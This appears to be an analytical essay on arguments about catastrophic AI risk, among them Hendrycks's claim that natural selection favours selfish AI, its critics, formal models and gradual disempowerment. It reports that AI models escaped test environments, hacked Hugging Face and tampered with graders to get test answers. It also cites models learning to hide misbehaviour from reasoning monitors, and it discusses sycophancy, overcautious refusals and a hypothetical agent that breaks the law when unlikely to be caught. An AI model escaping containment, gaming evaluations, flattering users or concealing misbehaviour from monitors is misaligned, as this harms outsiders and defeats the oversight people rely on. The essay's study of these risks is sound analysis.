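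Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give some reasons to think that societies could. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it, however quickly its capabilities improve. They want policymakers to focus on making societies more resilient. If they are right, institutions may have time to respond to one harm before the next.

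In the *Overview*, Hendrycks and colleagues also shift the burden of proof to developers, who they say should give positive evidence of safety before training a powerful model. They note that nobody needs evidence that a gun is loaded to refuse Russian roulette. The comparison will persuade people who already think AI is dangerous. But a player of Russian roulette knows that there is a bullet in the revolver, whereas critics of the *Overview* doubt that AI poses a catastrophic danger at all.

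The authors would accept AI's risks for its benefits only if existential risk were negligible, for example under 0.001 per cent per century. That is one chance in 100,000, or 80,000 expected deaths among eight billion people. The median researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a figure 5,000 times as high, though without a time limit. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a risk is this small, so the standard might delay development for a very long time. The authors favour slow development anyway, but their claim that the risk is "too high" for rapid development to be prudent relies on a probability they have not given.

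### The categories and real events

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and hacked other organisations. Two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, which is a good example of proxy gaming. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026), the test measured how well the models could carry out complex cyberattacks, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that the models acted autonomously. The test score was a proxy for hacking skill, which the models did show in the attack.

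Anthropic's incidents look more like organisational accidents. Three Claude models had internet access by mistake during security tests, according to Defense One (2026), and the company found three incidents when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. That is about one run in 47,000, but most runs may not have given the model an opportunity to cause an incident, so the rate is a poor guide to what a model does when it has one. Anthropic reports that the models had their safety training but lacked the classifiers and monitoring that the company adds before general release, so some of what the *Overview* calls layers of defence were missing.

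These incidents show that current AI systems can harm outsiders and that leading developers can fail to contain them. They do not show that competition caused the lapses, or that the systems were seeking lasting power, since the models were taking hacking tests. The European Commission may open formal investigations, but in December it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers breaches during testing. The *Overview*'s proposal that developers argue for a model's safety before training begins would cover testing.

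The *Overview* illustrates weak safety culture with a story in which a risk officer resigns but cannot speak out because of a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 raised a similar worry about dissent. OpenAI accused him of leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, and that an earlier memo to the board about the company's weak security had counted against him. OpenAI denied that the memo led to his dismissal. The *Overview* recommends both protecting information and openness, so whether the dismissal was consistent with its advice depends on whose account is right.

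Competition does not dictate every decision, even at a leading company. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released its GPT-4 model in March 2023. But no rival had yet released a comparable model, so OpenAI may have lost little by waiting. Its delay does not show that a company would hold back while others overtook it, which is the situation that worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

### From joint control to deterrence

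In *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), Hendrycks proposed a different way to restrain the race between states. He wrote this national security plan with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the AI company Scale AI. The plan is organised largely around who poses the threat, and accidents inside companies no longer have their own heading. Deterrence is meant to stop rival states from using AI to dominate the others, and nonproliferation is meant to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from rogue actors. They add that states can become more competitive by using AI to strengthen their economies and militaries.

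Hendrycks and his co-authors call their form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project with covert cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on its data centres. Because each state expects this, none has much to gain from making such a bid. They think MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position.

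In the *Overview*, Hendrycks wanted countries to escape their rivalry through joint control. MAIM leaves the rivalry in place and uses each side's fear of the other to restrain both. The *Overview* also contains an objection to relying on deterrence, quoting former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig's warning that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". MAIM partly meets this objection, because a state that fears a rival's AI will escape control has a reason to sabotage it early. But the threat of sabotage does not make a state's own laboratories more careful and may make them more secretive.

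*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as a promising way to prevent a race, because it slows both sides, but as unlikely to halt AI development permanently. It also warns of military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missile strikes. A government might then have to decide whether to bomb a data centre based on its spies' beliefs about what was being trained there.

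## The argument that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks bases his case that a gradual handover of control to AI systems would end badly on two premises:

1. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Strictly, a premise about what may happen supports only a conclusion about what may happen. In lecture slides, he makes the stronger claim that advanced AIs "will be selfish", although the second premise there still contains the word "may".

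In a hypothetical example of how this process might work, companies give their AI agents goals along with limits such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes the limit to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent may obey the law nearly all the time, but it can commit a crime when doing so would be profitable and nobody is likely to notice, so it tends to earn more. Rivals then copy the company or lose business to it.

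Hendrycks uses "selfish" in the biological sense. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother mate again sooner, and the genes of lions that do this spread. The lions need no malice or knowledge of genes. Likewise, an AI is selfish if it spreads its own information at human expense, whether or not it intends harm. An AI that does a clerk's work and leaves the clerk unemployed has behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of humans.

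### The conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions under which natural selection occurs, and none of them involves genes. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three:

- Variation: individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users want AIs for different tasks and adapt them accordingly.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse data and designs even when they train a new model from scratch.
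- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others. People copy, imitate and keep using the AIs that serve them best.

In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks (2023) gives the example of the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Platforms kept and refined the algorithms that held users' attention and discontinued the others, so the most addictive ones survived. Platforms that refused to use them lost out to those that did.

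Because the three conditions hold, Hendrycks thinks the only open question is how intense the selection will be, which depends on how fast AIs change, how many kinds there are and how hard their makers compete. But the conditions are easy to meet. His table of things that evolve includes car designs, musical genres and political parties, and he grants that not all of them threaten humanity, since cars are not agents and political parties cannot exist without people. Selection alone therefore does not establish the danger, which comes from what AIs might be able to do without humans.

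An appendix contrasts this view with the misalignment argument, in which a flaw in training gives one very capable system the wrong goal and it suddenly takes over. Hendrycks instead expects many AIs. Even if most developers trained theirs well, selection would spread the harmful ones, and human control would erode until people became a "second-class species". He also thinks competition makes some older scenarios less likely. Bostrom's famous example of an AI obsessed with making paperclips would do badly against rivals without that obsession.

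### Why cooperation might not protect people

Evolution has also produced generosity. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that have failed to feed, and people often help strangers. Hendrycks examines the mechanisms behind such behaviour and argues that several would fail between humans and AIs.

Reciprocity benefits an agent only while the other side can return the favour. People have something to offer an AI about as capable as they are, but perhaps very little to one that is far superior, much as humans seldom cooperate with ravens. Relatives help each other because they share genes. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. Humans and AIs have so little information in common that AIs would tend to help one another instead. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but the correct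 version supports his conclusion.) Selection between groups would not favour cooperation with humans either if AI-only groups did better than mixed ones.

Hendrycks also answers the objection that more intelligent AIs might be more moral. He argues that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. An AI maximising pleasure, for example, might replace humans with digital minds that need less space and energy.

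Hendrycks proposes several safeguards but does not think any of them is enough on its own. Developers could train an AI to simulate a "moral parliament", in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. They could also add an artificial conscience that blocks immoral actions, and build tools to inspect an AI's internal workings. AIs with different goals could form a coalition to restrain any single AI that sought too much power, though it would be catastrophic if they colluded against humans. Governments could regulate AI as they do aviation, and could cooperate to end the competition that drives selection.

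Hendrycks also advises against giving AIs rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to influence which AIs spread. This advice makes sense only if people still have that ability.

### Calculating the effect of selection

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites but does not write out, describes how selection changes the average of any trait. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version of it. In simple notation:

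Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *W* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *W*

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait and *Z* is the population's average. The number of copies an individual leaves is *w*, with average *W*, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is the effect of changes to the trait during copying.

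Suppose half of a population of AIs never break the law (*z* = 0) and half break it when they are unlikely to get caught (*z* = 1). Companies copy the second kind 20 per cent more, so *w* is 1 for the first kind and 1.2 for the second, and *W* is 1.1. The copies are exact, so the second term is zero. The covariance is 0.6 − (1.1 × 0.5) = 0.05, and dividing by 1.1 gives 0.045. The law-breakers' share therefore rises from 50 to 54.5 per cent in one round. Their ratio to the others grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, and after ten rounds they make up 86 per cent of the population.

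If inspectors find and delete a quarter of the law-breaking copies in each round, each law-breaker leaves 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 copies, fewer than a law-abiding AI does.

| Law-breaking copies deleted each round | Law-breakers' share after one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 86% |
| 10% | 51.9% | 68% |
| 16.7% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 47.4% | 26% |

Deleting one in six law-breakers would cancel their advantage, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. If the inspectors who delete a quarter of the law-breakers also mistakenly deleted a tenth of the law-abiding AIs, both kinds would leave 0.9 copies per AI and their shares would stay the same.

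The figures are invented, but they illustrate the dispute. The equation holds whether greedy buyers or careful inspectors cause the differences in *w*. Whether selfish AIs spread depends on who sets fitness and how well those people can tell selfish AIs from unselfish ones.

### Breeding or natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but compare AI development to animal breeding. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. Dogs meet the three conditions as fully as lions do, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". They say he uses Lewontin's broad meaning to argue that AIs undergo natural selection, and a narrower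 one, selection with nobody choosing, to argue that it produces selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AIs would not necessarily be safe, since an army could breed AIs to be lethal, as people have bred dogs to fight. The comparison with domestication also holds only while humans control which AIs spread. If AIs began to copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger.

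Hendrycks had anticipated the objection in an appendix. He argues that people who choose between AIs can rarely choose what they would ideally want, because they have to stay competitive. A developer who rejects selfish AIs may lose to one who does not. Hendrycks sees no useful difference between natural selection and a person selecting an AI to make it more competitive, so in his view nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

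This reply stretches "natural selection" too far to support his argument. If the term covers every choice made under competition, it also covers the market's choice of safer aircraft. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying has become much safer while airlines competed fiercely, partly because passengers avoid airlines with bad records. Natural selection in this broad sense sometimes produces selfish products and sometimes safe ones, so the first premise can no longer be used to predict which we will get. Hendrycks could save the premise by also stretching "selfish" to mean good at spreading one's own information, which is true of whatever spreads. But then a cocker spaniel's floppy ears would count as selfish because they lead breeders to produce more spaniels, even though nobody has reason to fear them.

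The remaining claim is that market competition will reward AIs for traits that harm people. The law-breaking agent is a good example, and the comparison with aviation is less reassuring here. Passengers die in plane crashes, so they have good reason to prefer a safe airline. However, a company whose AI deceives regulators keeps the profit while other people bear the harm. Its customers may not object, and preventing the harm would require regulation.

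Hendrycks also argues that selection against selfish AIs may only teach them to hide their selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with selfish aims to hide must already be selfish, so the argument risks becoming circular. But deception can spread without hidden aims. A green tree pit viper, for example, looks like a vine without intending to deceive. Similarly, if inspectors delete the AIs they can see misbehaving, those whose misbehaviour is harder to see will leave more copies. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour instead of stopping. In the example above, if better concealment cut the deletion rate from 25 to 10 per cent, the law-breakers would grow to 68 per cent of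 the population instead of shrinking to 26 per cent.

### What companies have selected so far

*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) notes that when a chatbot does something dangerous, its maker quickly tries to eliminate the behaviour. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. Hendrycks had warned in 2023 that rewarding AIs for what people approve of could make them sycophantic. The episode supports both sides, since users' approval had favoured the flattery but the company then removed it. However, the flattery was blatant, and OpenAI might have kept a milder kind that users enjoyed.

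Hendrycks also predicted that people would grow attached to charming AIs and resist their removal. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users protested that it soon restored the old model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. Users' affection kept the model in use for about six months longer, which counts as fitness in Hendrycks's sense, but OpenAI could still switch it off.

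Companies have sometimes made their models more cautious than customers want. Boudry notes that some language models avoid sensitive topics so thoroughly that users complain they are boring. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition always favours fewer limits, although a company may expect to lose more business from an offensive answer than from a dull one.

Human control over how AI systems reproduce may also weaken. Boudry and Friederich pointed out that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself, but by 2026, according to Harris, AI systems played a substantial and growing role in designing their successors. People still decide which systems get computing power, so AI remains domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense. But as people leave more of the design work to AI systems, they will know less about the systems they are selecting.

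### Formal models

Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions from verbal arguments, although biology and economics have many formal models. He reported in 2023 that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and asked what model justified announcing that figure. Nothing in Hendrycks's paper yields such a figure. Cowen wanted a model to assume that people will copy the AIs that please them, at least at first, and that they can offer AIs contracts that reward good work, as employers do with employees.

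Lo and Zhao have since built a model with similar features. Each AI can spend all its resources on copying itself, or spend a fraction *c* of them on a service to humans. In each round there is a chance *p* of a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, that hits every AI of the same family at once. Humans then restore each helpful AI with probability *s* and each unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. If humans offer no other reward, selection favours helpful behaviour with a frequency of:

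*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*k*/(2*s* − 1)

If the result is negative, *f* is zero, and if it is above one, *f* is one. The first term is the value of helping as a form of insurance. The other two terms reduce that value, because unhelpful AIs are sometimes restored by mistake and because AIs may be able to restore themselves. The variable *k* is the ratio of the AIs' capacity for restoration to that of humans.

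In a hypothetical example, a shock has a 2 per cent chance of occurring and helping uses 10 per cent of an AI's resources. If humans never make mistakes and AIs cannot restore themselves, selection favours helping 20 per cent of the time. This share falls to zero if humans' accuracy drops below about 86 per cent. Even with perfect accuracy, it also falls to zero once AIs have about a fifth of humans' capacity to restore them.

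Rewards in normal times work much better. Selection favours AIs that always help if (2*s* − 1) times the reward is at least equal to the cost. At 90 per cent accuracy, a reward worth 12.5 per cent of what an AI normally earns would be enough. This supports Cowen's suggestion about contracts. But Lo and Zhao find that the arrangement may not last. AIs may stop needing human help, which is Hendrycks's point about reciprocity. People may also stop checking which AIs deserve a reward, because checking takes resources and everyone benefits when someone else does it. And selection may favour some helpful behaviour but not enough for humans to survive.

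Harris models AIs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. Humans determine fitness in this model, as Boudry and Friederich expect, but that does not guarantee safety. If deceiving the evaluators raises an AI's fitness above the level its real ability would give it, selection favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests that developers could reduce the risk by allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of human judgement.

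Such tests would also need protection. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats test scores as the main selection pressure, because models with high scores attract more users and so have more descendants. According to Lo and Zhao, in the OpenAI evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face, much of the activity of roughly 1,200 agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion.

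These models provide the theory Cowen asked for, and they show that Hendrycks's conclusion holds only under certain conditions. They do not justify a figure of 80 per cent, since nobody has measured how accurately people reward good behaviour in AIs or how much AIs gain from deception.

### Losing control without selfish AIs

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI sought power. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because these systems need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AIs could fill nearly all of these roles more cheaply, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people want. The governments of some oil-rich states can already ignore their citizens more easily because they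 don't depend on taxing them.

People might try to stop this by voting for new laws or a share of the profits. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these remedies can create new problems. If citizens came to depend on state payments funded by AI companies, power would shift from them to the state. Companies would also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. If obedient AIs replaced soldiers, the army would no longer include people who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

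Boudry and Friederich's objection does not apply to this argument, which could hold even if every AI were friendly and did exactly what its owner asked. The argument also gives a reason to think the loss would be permanent, since people would no longer have labour to withhold or a realistic chance of revolt. But it assumes that AIs will replace people in almost every role, and that voters will not protect themselves while they still have power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of this kind also assume uninterrupted technological progress. Retired people in many democracies do little paid work but still have great political influence, so a group's power does not always depend on its labour. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still need other people's labour.
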